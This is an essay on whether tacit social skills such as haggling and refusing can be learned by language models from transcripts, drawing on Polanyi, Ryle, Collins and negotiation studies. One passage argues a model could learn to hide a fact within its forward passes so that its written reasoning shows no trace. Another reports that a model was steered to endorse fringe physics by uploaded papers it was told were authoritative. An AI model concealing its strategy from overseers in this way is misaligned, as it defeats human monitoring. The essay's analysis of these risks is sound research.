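# Whether tacit human social know-how is recoverable from written text

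## What the question asks

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. It is usually summarized by his remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which Smith (2003), in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, traces to the opening pages of *The Tacit Dimension*. The stock example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may keep his balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he does it. People also read moods in faces every day but can name only vaguely the signs they go by, and Polanyi counted this as the same kind of knowledge.

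Polanyi's explanation was that a person attends to a whole, such as a mood or the stroke of a bat, by relying on particulars he is not attending to. If he switches his attention to the particulars, his performance suffers, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. Polanyi allowed that later study can identify some of the particulars. So a skill can be tacit even if someone could describe it, as long as the person had the skill before anyone had the description and could do without it.

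Gilbert Ryle had already drawn a related distinction, between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them correctly but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim suits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would itself have to be applied, and so on without end. Several of Ryle's other examples are social, such as making good jokes, behaving at funerals and persuading juries. He thought that written rules belong in "manuals for novices" and that experts can show what they know only by doing it.

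Philosophers still argue over the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later address that borrows Ryle's title, questions whether these are two types of knowledge. However that dispute is resolved, whether written text can carry social skill depends on the simpler observation that someone can have a skill without being able to state it, and can recite the statement without having the skill.

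Much of social life depends on tacit know-how. People bargain, persuade, save face and conceal things, mostly without being able to explain how, and they leave records of this in transcripts, emails and forum threads. Texts like these, which record people acting on one another, are behavioural traces. Language models train on them and also on explicit descriptions, which are texts that set out how people behave or should behave. The question is how much of the skill a model could learn from the traces.

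### One sale, told twice

Deepak Malhotra of Harvard Business School gives four rules for making concessions in *Four Strategies for Making Concessions in Negotiation*, advice for practitioners from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. He says negotiators should label their concessions so that the other side cannot overlook them, and say what they want in return. Where trust is low, they should tie a concession to a specific one from the other side. They should also make concessions in instalments. For example, a house buyer who is ready to go up by $40,000 will often do better by offering $30,000 more and then another $10,000 than by offering the full increase at once. The Program on Negotiation also recommends starting with the largest concession and making each later one smaller, based on research by Kian Siong Tey and colleagues.

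In these terms, the sale of a used television might go as follows. The buyer opens well below the asking price. The seller labels a concession, comes down part of the way and adds a small extra. The buyer comes up, the seller comes down again by a smaller amount, and they agree on a price.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected a transcript of such a sale for *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play buyers and sellers of goods from real Craigslist postings, and collected 6,682 typed dialogues. In this one, the television is about ten years old and listed at $275, and the researchers have privately given the buyer a target of $192. After greetings, the buyer asks about scratches and mentions a recent repair, and the seller replies that the set "works like a champ". The buyer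 doesn't raise the price until the fifth message, which says $275 is "a little high" for a set of that age and offers $150. The seller is willing to come down but says $150 is "a little too low", and proposes $245 with free delivery "if you are not too far from me". The buyer repeats that the set is ten years old and offers $225 with delivery, and the seller accepts.

Malhotra's rules fit this exchange reasonably well. The seller labels the concession and lowers the price in shrinking instalments, first by $30 and then by $20. But the rules don't cover most of what the two people had to work out on the spot. The buyer doesn't bring up the price until the seller has vouched for the set. The seller agrees in principle to a reduction before rejecting the buyer's figure, and does so without using the word "no". The seller then offers delivery on a condition, and the buyer's next message keeps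 the delivery but leaves out the condition. The buyer also raises the offer by $75 in one step, against the advice about instalments, and ends up $33 above their private target.

Neither of them reveals a limit. The $192 figure never appears in the messages and is known only because the researchers assigned it. It is a latent state, meaning an unstated fact, such as a speaker's aim, belief or skill, that affects what the speaker says.

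Summaries lose this material quickly. He and colleagues also wrote a program that reduces each message to a bare act, and it renders the bargaining as "propose 150, counter 245, counter 225, agree." This omits the free delivery, which was part of what the buyer got for raising the offer. They intended these acts as an outline and did not claim that they held the full meaning. The transcript also leaves things out. It preserves the order of the moves but not the pauses, and a worker who plays a buyer is not spending his own money.

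Recorded speech can fill the first of those gaps. Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just Say No?*, compared assertiveness handbooks with the findings of conversation analysts, who transcribe speech and time its pauses to tenths of a second. The handbooks tell readers to refuse with a plain "no" and no excuses. In one example from the recordings, a man invites a woman to dinner on Saturday. She waits four-tenths of a second, says "well", says that it would be great, and then mentions a promise to somebody else, which is enough to refuse without saying "no". Recorded refusals often include this kind of delay, preface, softener and excuse, so someone who had only the handbooks would badly misjudge how competent speakers refuse.

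However, Kitzinger and Frith also ran focus groups with 58 school and university students, mostly about refusing sex, and the young women could describe much of this pattern. They knew that a refusal needs a reason, and that people take it better when the reason is being unable rather than unwilling. Some of what the handbooks omit is therefore not tacit, because people could state it if asked.

### How a model learns from text

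A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During next-token training, the network does this for a stretch of existing text, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did follow. The procedure repeats this over an enormous body of text. A model trained this way is a next-token predictor.

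Suppose the seller's reply in the television sale is cut off just before the figure of 245. A network needs only grammar to expect a number there, but if it has also learned how sellers tend to answer a bid of 150 on a listing of 275, it can concentrate its probability on figures between the two. This will usually improve its prediction, even though nobody tells it what a concession is.

This first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It will write the next line for a shrewd buyer or a hopeless one, depending on which the text so far suggests. Developers then usually train it further, on examples, human preferences or rewards, so that it acts as an assistant. The public mostly uses these post-trained models.

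If a post-trained model bargains well, it may have learned the skill from human traces or from the later rewards. The second possibility is serious because improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report. He et al. studied the same contrast on a small scale. They trained some of their bargaining systems to imitate the human dialogues and then to earn a reward, such as one for a better price, a fairer split or simply a longer conversation. A good result from a system trained on rewards would be weak evidence of what it had learned from the dialogues alone.

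A forward pass is a single run of the network, from the input text to the probabilities for the next token. The computation within a pass leaves no written reasoning for people to read. A model can also reason in writing, by generating intermediate text that becomes input for later passes, and people can read that text.

### Four premises

The argument that a next-token predictor could acquire social know-how from traces has four premises:

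1. Skill shapes conduct. Put in the same position, skilled and unskilled people say and do different things.
2. Enough of that difference survives in writing.
3. Next-token training picks it up.
4. The model can use what it has picked up when it acts.

"Recoverable" can therefore mean three things, which correspond to the last three premises. The skill is present in the text if some analyst with some method could find it. It is learnable if prediction training does find it. It is usable if the model then deals more skilfully with a live counterpart. Each needs its own test, because skill could be present without being learnable by this kind of training, and a model could learn it without being able to act on it.

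The first premise looks the safest, but it still needs evidence that talk affects a negotiation in ways that offers alone do not. In *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people bargained over a house listed at $240,000, once by typing only numbers and once, with a new partner, by talking over an audio link. The average agreed price was almost the same. When talking, however, pairs made an average of 6.1 new offers instead of 17.9 and reached agreement 97% of the time instead of 90%. The standard deviation of the agreed prices also fell from $10,400 to $3,100. This comparison does not isolate the effect of word choice, because the talkers also had tone of voice and a quicker medium.

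Heddaya and colleagues cite a more relevant result from Lee and Ames (2017), that saying "I can't pay more" has a greater effect on a seller's view of what the buyer would pay than saying "it's not worth more". The television buyer used only the second kind of argument.

A common objection to the second premise is that language models rely on "our capacity to formulate and write down knowledge", as Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues (2025) put it in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, and that people never formulate much of what they know. This is a good objection to learning from descriptions, but it has much less force against learning from traces, because the television seller bargained in writing without formulating anything about bargaining. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports a case of this kind from maths tutoring, in which guidance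 that a model drew from expert tutors' conversations led to better responses than guidance the experts had put into words themselves.

A harder objection is that some skill depends on exchanges that nobody writes down. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises an argument Collins and Thorne made the same year that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community rather than to any one member. They argue that this knowledge forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently access it.

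The third premise could fail even if the text contained everything. Grammar, topic and habit already make many tokens easy to predict, and a network might predict quite well from those alone. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, which requires internal states that have a meaning, a syntactic structure and a systematic causal role. Davies himself had denied that neural networks could have such knowledge. If Budding is right, the architecture is no barrier in principle. But Budding is chiefly concerned with semantic knowledge, and Davies's notion of the tacit also differs from Ryle's because it depends on what produces the output rather than on how good the performance is. Budding's argument leaves open whether any network has learned to haggle.

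Ryle's chess player is a reason for caution about the fourth premise. "Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues" (He et al., 2018) reports a similar case. A network trained word by word on human dialogues typically gave in too easily when it bargained with a person. Systems trained only on the dialogue acts, such as proposing a price, negotiated better, even before any training on reward. Those networks were tiny by present standards, so the result is poor evidence about what current models can do, but it shows that a model can imitate human dialogue fluently and still bargain badly.

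Ryle distinguished drill, which produces blind habits like a circus seal's, from training, which enables a learner to judge and correct his own performance. A sceptic would say that learning to predict the next token is drill on a vast scale. The best evidence against this view would be a model acting skilfully in a situation unlike those in its training text.

The answer matters for a worry in AI safety known as scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims in order to gain power or avoid correction. People hope to catch a scheming model by reading its written reasoning, which would reveal any plan the model has to spell out. But the television buyer kept the $192 out of the whole conversation, apparently without first planning this in writing, and people do this kind of thing constantly. If a model can absorb such conduct from traces, it might withhold a fact or time a disclosure within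 its forward passes, and its written reasoning might then show no sign of the strategy. This would make the model able to scheme but wouldn't give it a motive. All four premises would also have to hold for concealment in particular, where the traces are least likely to state what the speaker was hiding.

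## Whether social skill can be had without living among people

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued since 1990 that people get an essential part of their social knowledge by living in a group, and that machines can't get it because they don't live in one. If he is right, a model could read every transcript ever made and still lack that knowledge.

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from stating it.

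Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Collins's example from science is an early type of gas laser. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, the obvious place for it, and the laser failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which could work because it kept one lead short. They didn't need to know why, and the explanation was published only later. A social example would be a letting agent who knows that a certain landlord gives way on the deposit if a tenant asks twice, but has never thought to tell the trainee.

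Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. A social example is keeping one's voice level while bluffing.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. Knowing how to greet people is an example. A soldier can repeat the same salute all day, but somebody who greeted everyone with identical words and gestures would soon seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign. In the television sale, offering delivery "if you are not too far from me" suits a stranger on Craigslist but would be odd if the buyer were the seller's brother.

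A written record can easily carry relational knowledge, since somebody may write the fact down or the landlord's emails may show him giving way. It can't carry the muscular control that keeps a voice level, but a typed negotiation doesn't require any. The dispute is over collective knowledge. Lowney (2026) explains in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins thinks relational and somatic knowledge can both be made explicit in principle, and that only collective knowledge resists this.

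### The argument from socialisation

Collins's argument has roughly five steps:

1. Acting well in a social setting means varying what one does with the context, and the group determines which variations are right.
2. No set of instructions settles these variations in advance, because people have to interpret any instruction and the group's practice keeps moving.
3. A person therefore acquires the knowledge by immersion in the group, above all in its talk.
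4. Language models learn from writing, which lags behind talk, and nobody invites them into the room.
5. So they lack collective tacit knowledge. Where they seem to have it, they are reproducing judgements that people have already written down.

The first step rests on the strong claim that knowledge resides in a society as a whole. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the 2010 book, Taber (2013) reports that Collins compares the links between people's brains in a society to the links between neurones in a single brain, and regards individuals as parasites on what the whole society knows.

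The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. Even if no list of rules can capture how to greet people, live company may not be the only way to learn it. A very large number of examples might also teach it, and neural networks learn from examples. Collins used to direct his argument at expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* records that he extended it to neural networks in 2018, arguing that they match precedents without acquiring social understanding. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, now accept that such networks come much closer than earlier machines to being embedded in human society. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, which is about what the models have access to.

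Collins and Thorne support that step with a case from physics. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the design of their detectors. The author was a physics professor, and one recipient commented, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The recipients still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to follow it up. Collins compiled eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. Several concerned reputation: the recipients had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had achieved little, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The recipients also found something off in the style, and saw the paper as a typical crank attack on relativity, of a kind whose time had passed. Collins added that their training had directed their attention elsewhere. Collins and Thorne trace nearly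 all of this to years of talk among insiders.

Much of it has a written counterpart, however. Citation patterns and publication records are public, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" through the statistics of physics writing. They reply that physicists would not accept such statistics as a substitute, because the statistics would rule out every radical idea from the start. Experts do sometimes consider a wild claim, especially from someone they respect. But some of their reactions to surprising claims are also recorded in writing, and a model could in principle learn from those. The survey doesn't show whether any model has, since no model took part.

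Talk and writing are also less distinct than the argument requires. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation, provided the people involved already got to know each other face to face. Some of the knowledge they consider out of reach must then exist as text in private mailboxes. They even imagine placing a model that can handle speech among the physicists, where it might learn as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, and they want its exposure to be structured like a human upbringing. These are serious practical obstacles, but not a barrier in principle.

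For social skill, the argument's strength depends on how private the group is. It is strong for a trade union's inner circle, whose members work out in person whom to trust this month. It is much weaker for haggling or declining an invitation, which millions of people do in writing under conventions that change slowly.

### Two tests on language models

Collins and Thorne also tried an experiment with the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In their version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 language models they tried recommended switching, as in the ordinary puzzle. All ten people whose answers they counted raised the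 possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

Some of this striking contrast comes from how Collins and Thorne selected the answers. They discarded four of the fourteen human replies, two from people who didn't explain their answer and two from people who got stuck on the original solution, but they kept every model's answer. The models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

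Collins and Thorne expect models to pass within a year or two of publication, because people will by then have discussed the puzzle in writing. They also use this to explain why ChatGPT failed a version with glass doors in 2023 but later passed it. This explanation fits both failure and success, unless someone keeps testing models on puzzles that nobody has yet discussed. Collins did try one more variant, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

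A second set of tests is closer to the fringe-paper case. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked a panel of models to write up a supposed detection of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two of the write-ups mentioned that neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none mentioned that the detector could not have picked up such a heavy system. An insider would have objected at once, but the prompt presented the finding as fact and asked for a journal paper, so the failure may partly reflect assistants' training to do what users ask.

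Collins and colleagues then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. In several questions they invited it to endorse ideas popular on the fringe, such as deriving the constant from the best way to pack spheres. It declined, and two experts scored its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. When the researchers uploaded ten fringe papers and told the system to treat them as authoritative, the scores fell almost to zero. They rightly present this as a warning about manipulation, but the unaltered system had told fringe from mainstream without sitting in on any physicist's conversation. Collins could fairly answer that mainstream physicists settled these matters in print long ago, so the result doesn't apply to the research front, where he thinks talk matters most.

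### Fluency without practice

Collins's own earlier work also counts in favour of learning from language. He and Robert Evans developed the idea of interactional expertise, which is fluency in the talk of a field without the ability to do its work. A coach who never played the sport may have it, and so may the manager of a technical project. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, hold that a community needs both language and practice to form its understanding of the world, but that an individual can acquire this understanding from the language alone. The strongest form of their hypothesis is that such a person could do as well as a practitioner in any test that involves only language. They offer it as a conjecture that may be wrong.

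Collins and Evans test the hypothesis with imitation games, which are Turing tests with a person in place of the machine. A judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender, and tries to tell from their answers which is which. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade of immersion. The conditions helped him, since the organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and edited the dialogues to remove signs of style. Collins and Evans also tested people who had been blind from a very early age and had spent their lives surrounded by sighted people's talk. They expected this test to show where the hypothesis failed, and were surprised when it didn't.

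These games support the case for recoverability in two ways. They suggest that someone can learn without taking part in the practice, so it need not matter that a model has never bought a television. They also support the premise that differences in social knowledge between groups show up in words. In recent games, male judges identified women pretending to be men, and female judges identified men pretending to be women, more often than expected by chance.

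The successful pretenders had all learned from live talk, so their success does not show that text would be enough. Collins and Evans refuse to count classroom teaching or popular reading as a source of interactional expertise, and suggest asking how long a person has spent immersed in the experts' spoken conversation. Someone learning in conversation has to speak before he knows how other people will take a remark, and they then correct him, tease him or change the subject. Next-token training is similar in a limited way, since the network makes a prediction and is then adjusted to fit the actual text, but nobody in the text is reacting to the network's output.

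Collins illustrates what reading leaves out with an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. They disagreed about whether work on a 40-metre prototype had revealed all the noise that would affect detectors four kilometres long. Barish said the extra length alone would supply the missing sensitivity, which seemed to settle the matter. Collins breaks off the published transcript here and challenges readers of his book to work out his next move. If they can't, he tells them, they have less interactional expertise than he has, however well they followed the physics. Collins had asked whether the prototype was running with "power recycling", an arrangement the large detectors would need. It wasn't, and Barish granted that power recycling could introduce new noise, though only of a kind he considered boring.

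Most readers would probably fail this challenge, but Collins wrote the book to explain the physics to outsiders, so the book is mainly explicit description. The transcript of the quarrel is a behavioural trace, and someone who had read thousands of such quarrels might well think to ask how the prototype was set up. Answering the question requires comparing people who learned from talk with people who learned from records of talk, and Collins and Evans don't report such a comparison.

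They do suggest that fluency gained without taking part in a practice fades or becomes distorted without continued exposure to practitioners' talk. The same would apply to a model whose training text ends on a certain date, at least for conventions that change quickly.

### Rules inside a network

Budding's case in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, depends on what happens inside the network. Davies's notion lies between two others. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is stored where the system can look it up, and it merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to match. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nothing in it states the rule but its internal workings produce behaviour in the way the rule describes. He sets three constraints:

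- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs follow one pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism must account for all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs in such a pattern must share some property, as the system represents them, that sets this mechanism going.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. It might have memorised each question separately, or one component might handle them all. An experimenter can tell which by altering a component that produces one of the answers. All the answers about the tower will change together if the network is causally systematic, but only one will change if it has memorised the questions separately.

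Davies thought that neural networks fail the syntactic constraint. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no fixed property. Budding replies that the constraint is stricter than necessary. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity serves the same function as a shared property because it causes the model to process similar inputs in similar ways.

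Her main evidence is an experiment published in 2022, in which Meng and colleagues altered one component of a language model so that it gave Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as causal systematicity requires. Budding rightly calls the evidence preliminary. The transfer was imperfect, the model was an early one, and a later team found that edits in other places worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method had located the fact.

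An equivalent finding for haggling would identify a component that responds to low offers however buyers phrase them. Altering it would change the seller's reply to all low offers without changing the greetings. Budding cites no such finding.

Davies's sense of tacit knowledge is weaker than Collins's. It requires only a rule that really drives behaviour, however bad the performance, so a network that met every low offer with an insult could qualify. Collins requires conduct that the group would accept, including in situations nobody has met before. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* treats Budding as disagreeing with Collins and Thorne on one question, but because the two senses differ, both sides could be right.

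### The body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, held that computers can't act intelligently because they have no bodies. He argued that people understand a chair as something to sit on because their knees bend and their legs get tired. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins took Lenat's side on this point. He said that a lion cub able to converse, if brought up among people, would learn to talk about chairs as they do "in spite of its funny legs". He argued that a community needs human bodies for its language to develop as it did, but that an individual member can learn the language without one.

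Dreyfus and his colleague Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back. Their reply exposes a gap in the evidence, because everyone who has learned from talk has had a body. Collins had been hungry, tired and embarrassed before he met a physicist. The blind participants in the imitation games had had such experiences too, and all of them could use these to make sense of what people told them. A language model trained only on text has nothing comparable to draw on. The games therefore can't show that language is enough for a learner with no body, because every participant had one. Collins and Evans warn that Sacks is not a reliable source on this question, and they now think their hypothesis needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development.

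The objection clearly applies to physical skills, such as holding someone's gaze or knowing when to touch a grieving friend's arm. It may also apply to some written skills, if they depend on sensing what will matter to a creature that gets cold and hungry. The goat puzzle could be an example, since the human respondents thought at once of milk and meat. But people have written a great deal about hunger, and Collins and Thorne allow that the familiar puzzle may instead have been so common in the training text that it outweighed the new detail. The objection is weakest for typed bargaining and forum disputes, where neither party can see or hear the other.

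Predictions about what computers cannot learn to do have a poor record. Lowney notes that Dreyfus and Collins both said computers would never drive cars in traffic, Dreyfus because driving was a bodily skill and Collins because it was a social one, yet computers now do so. Lowney thinks both had identified real skills but made mistakes in arguing that those skills were irreducible. The example proves little about learning from text, since a self-driving car has sensors and travels among other drivers.

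### What would change each side's mind

According to Lowney, in his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence* Collins requires a machine to show everyday common sense by passing a rigorous Turing test. His work with Thorne suggests a narrower test, in which models would have to deal correctly with new situations before anyone had written about them, and keep doing so as examiners invented more. In the fringe-paper case, a model could sort new submissions with author and journal names removed, and researchers could compare its choices with those of insiders. The model would have to agree with the insiders about which strange ideas deserve a hearing as well as which papers to ignore. Collins could not easily dismiss success as mimicry, because he and Thorne say their only question about machines is how well machines can mimic people.

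Testing human readers would help show whether text is enough. People could read the entire archive of a closed forum without posting, then try to pass as members in an imitation game. If they and a model trained on the same archive fail on the same questions, the archive probably lacks what members know. If the readers pass and the model fails, the knowledge is in the text but the model didn't learn it in training.

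Budding's case would weaken if edits to newer models stopped carrying over to paraphrases, or if changing almost any component had the same effect. A model trained only on text would be strong evidence against those who follow Dreyfus if it predicted, as well as people can, how an exhausted or frightened person would respond in an unfamiliar situation. Their opponents would have to concede part of their case if such a model did well elsewhere but kept making most of its mistakes about what bodies need and feel.

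## Social skill that people show but cannot state

If skilled people could fully describe what they do, a model could learn social skill from their descriptions and would have little need for behavioural traces. The first premise therefore matters most in its stronger form, that skill shapes conduct in ways people do not report. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people misreport the causes of their own behaviour, but much less of it concerns skilled behaviour.

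### Reports of one's own reasons

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of its studies, an interviewer in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly about position, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

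In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent and mannerisms attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. When asked about this, the second group reversed cause and effect. They said his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, and denied that their dislike had affected how they heard the accent.

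Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, much as they would for a stranger. Their explanation is right when the true cause is a plausible one. Latané and Darley's experiments on helping in emergencies fit this account. The more witnesses there were, the less likely any one of them was to help, but the witnesses insisted that the presence of others had not influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would have no influence.

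There are two problems with using these results to support the first premise. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they report that most of their own predictions about what would influence people failed too. The more serious problem is that choosing the right-hand stocking isn't a skill. The results show that unreported influences affect conduct, but such influences can make conduct worse as easily as better.

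An older experiment they describe comes closer to skill. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. Fewer than a third of them reported using the hint, and most said things like "It just dawned on me." Some people had also seen a useless hint first, and all of them credited that one. They had used the helpful cue without knowing it. However, this was a spatial puzzle, and spatial reasoning may be unusually hard to put into words.

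The main reply came from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that people can reliably report whatever they are attending to at the time, as when they think aloud while solving a problem, because it is in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks afterwards about something they never attended to, such as the position of the stockings, they have no memory of it and can only infer an answer. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave wrong answers because they were asked about things they had not attended to.

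Smith and Miller went further, objecting that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. They also reanalysed one study from the same research group to show that its participants did have some access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. For example, a shopper may know that she compared the feel of the fabrics without knowing that their position biased the comparison.

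These replies do more to defend introspection than to weaken the case for tacit know-how. Ericsson and Simon themselves note that a mental process tends to become automatic with repetition, until people can report few or none of its intermediate steps. If so, a seller who has dealt with a thousand low offers may be able to say less about how she does it than a beginner could, even though someone writing a negotiation manual would most want her account.

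The strongest evidence that people do know how they choose comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which made accurate reporting easier, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

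Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to observers and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, which counts against Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain their own behavior as they would explain a stranger's. The people who made the choices were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes than at reporting the weights. For example, they were less good at reporting whether they had simplified the problem by looking at only one attribute.

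This is a serious challenge to the broad claim that people are strangers to themselves, but it carries over poorly to bargaining. The experimenters listed the attributes on a screen, so participants could hardly avoid attending to them, whereas a seller gets no list of the features to weigh in a buyer's message.

### Learning by watching a negotiation

An experiment on business negotiation links know-how that people couldn't state to better results. Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven (2003), in *Learning Negotiations Skills*, had 122 students negotiate twice, face to face, and compared four ways of training them for the second negotiation:

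- Didactic learning: students read a one-page list of negotiating principles.
- Information revelation: students found out what the other side had wanted.
- Analogical learning: students compared examples that illustrated the same principle.
- Observational learning: students watched a video of a model negotiation.

A baseline group had no training beyond the experience of negotiating.

The students who watched the video and those who compared examples reached agreements that were better for both sides than the baseline group's. Both sides can gain when they care about different things and can trade concessions. The video group improved most. The groups that learned through a list of principles or information revelation did not differ significantly from any other group.

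Nadler and colleagues also asked students to write essays about the task, to find out how well they understood it. The understanding shown in the essays strongly predicted how well students negotiated in the group that had compared examples, but predicted it poorly in every other group. The video group, which had improved most, was the least able to state the principles that had helped it. Nadler and colleagues suggest that these students had acquired tacit knowledge.

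The result is close to the evidence required for the first premise, since it concerns a social skill and the people who learned the most were the least able to describe it. It also resembles the case of the maths tutors, where records of what they did gave better guidance than their own advice. But the list of principles did not do significantly worse than the video, so the experiment doesn't show that watching works better than reading. The 122 students were split into five groups of only about a dozen pairs each, and a study of this size can easily miss a moderate difference.

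The essays are also an uncertain measure of what the students knew. A student who had learned a useful move from the video, such as asking about the other side's priorities before naming a figure, might not have thought of it as a principle worth writing down. A more specific question might have prompted the student to mention it.

The model negotiation was also on video, so the students could hear tones of voice and see faces as well as follow the words. Nadler and colleagues didn't test a group that read a transcript instead. If such a group had improved as much as the video group, the experiment would be direct evidence that people can learn bargaining skill from a written record. The experiment does show that people can learn the skill by watching others use it, even if they can't state it afterwards.

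### Recovering the rules by hand

Conversation analysts study recordings of ordinary talk to find the regularities that speakers follow, mostly without asking speakers to explain themselves. They do by hand what a language model would have to do with the traces people leave in text, and their success is evidence that such regularities can be found.

The founding paper is *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), by Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. They wanted to explain how people who have not agreed on an order of speaking manage to talk mostly one at a time, with very short gaps and little overlap. They proposed that speakers build turns from units, such as a sentence, a phrase or a single word, and that listeners can foresee where a unit will end. At each possible end, three rules apply in order:

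1. If the current speaker has picked the next one, for example by asking somebody a question by name, that person should speak.
2. If not, anyone may start, and the first to do so gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the next possible end.

The overlaps that do occur support this account. They often happen when the listener starts talking just as the speaker reaches a possible end, but the speaker adds something optional, such as the listener's name. Few people could have stated these rules before 1974, although almost everyone follows them.

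A second finding, called preference organisation, is that people deliver the possible replies to an action, such as an invitation, in different ways. They generally accept at once and in few words, whereas their refusals tend to have the delays, softeners and excuses that the assertiveness handbooks leave out. Analysts call acceptance the "preferred" reply, but the term describes the reply's form and not what anyone wants, since a guest can promptly accept an invitation they would rather refuse.

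John Heritage discusses two recorded invitations in *Garfinkel and Ethnomethodology* (1984). In one, a woman asks why her friend doesn't come and see her sometimes. The friend starts saying "I would like to" before the invitation is finished. The other invitation is to come over for coffee that morning. The reply begins with a laughing breath and "well". The speaker then says that the offer is "awfully sweet", that she doesn't think she can make it that morning, and that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

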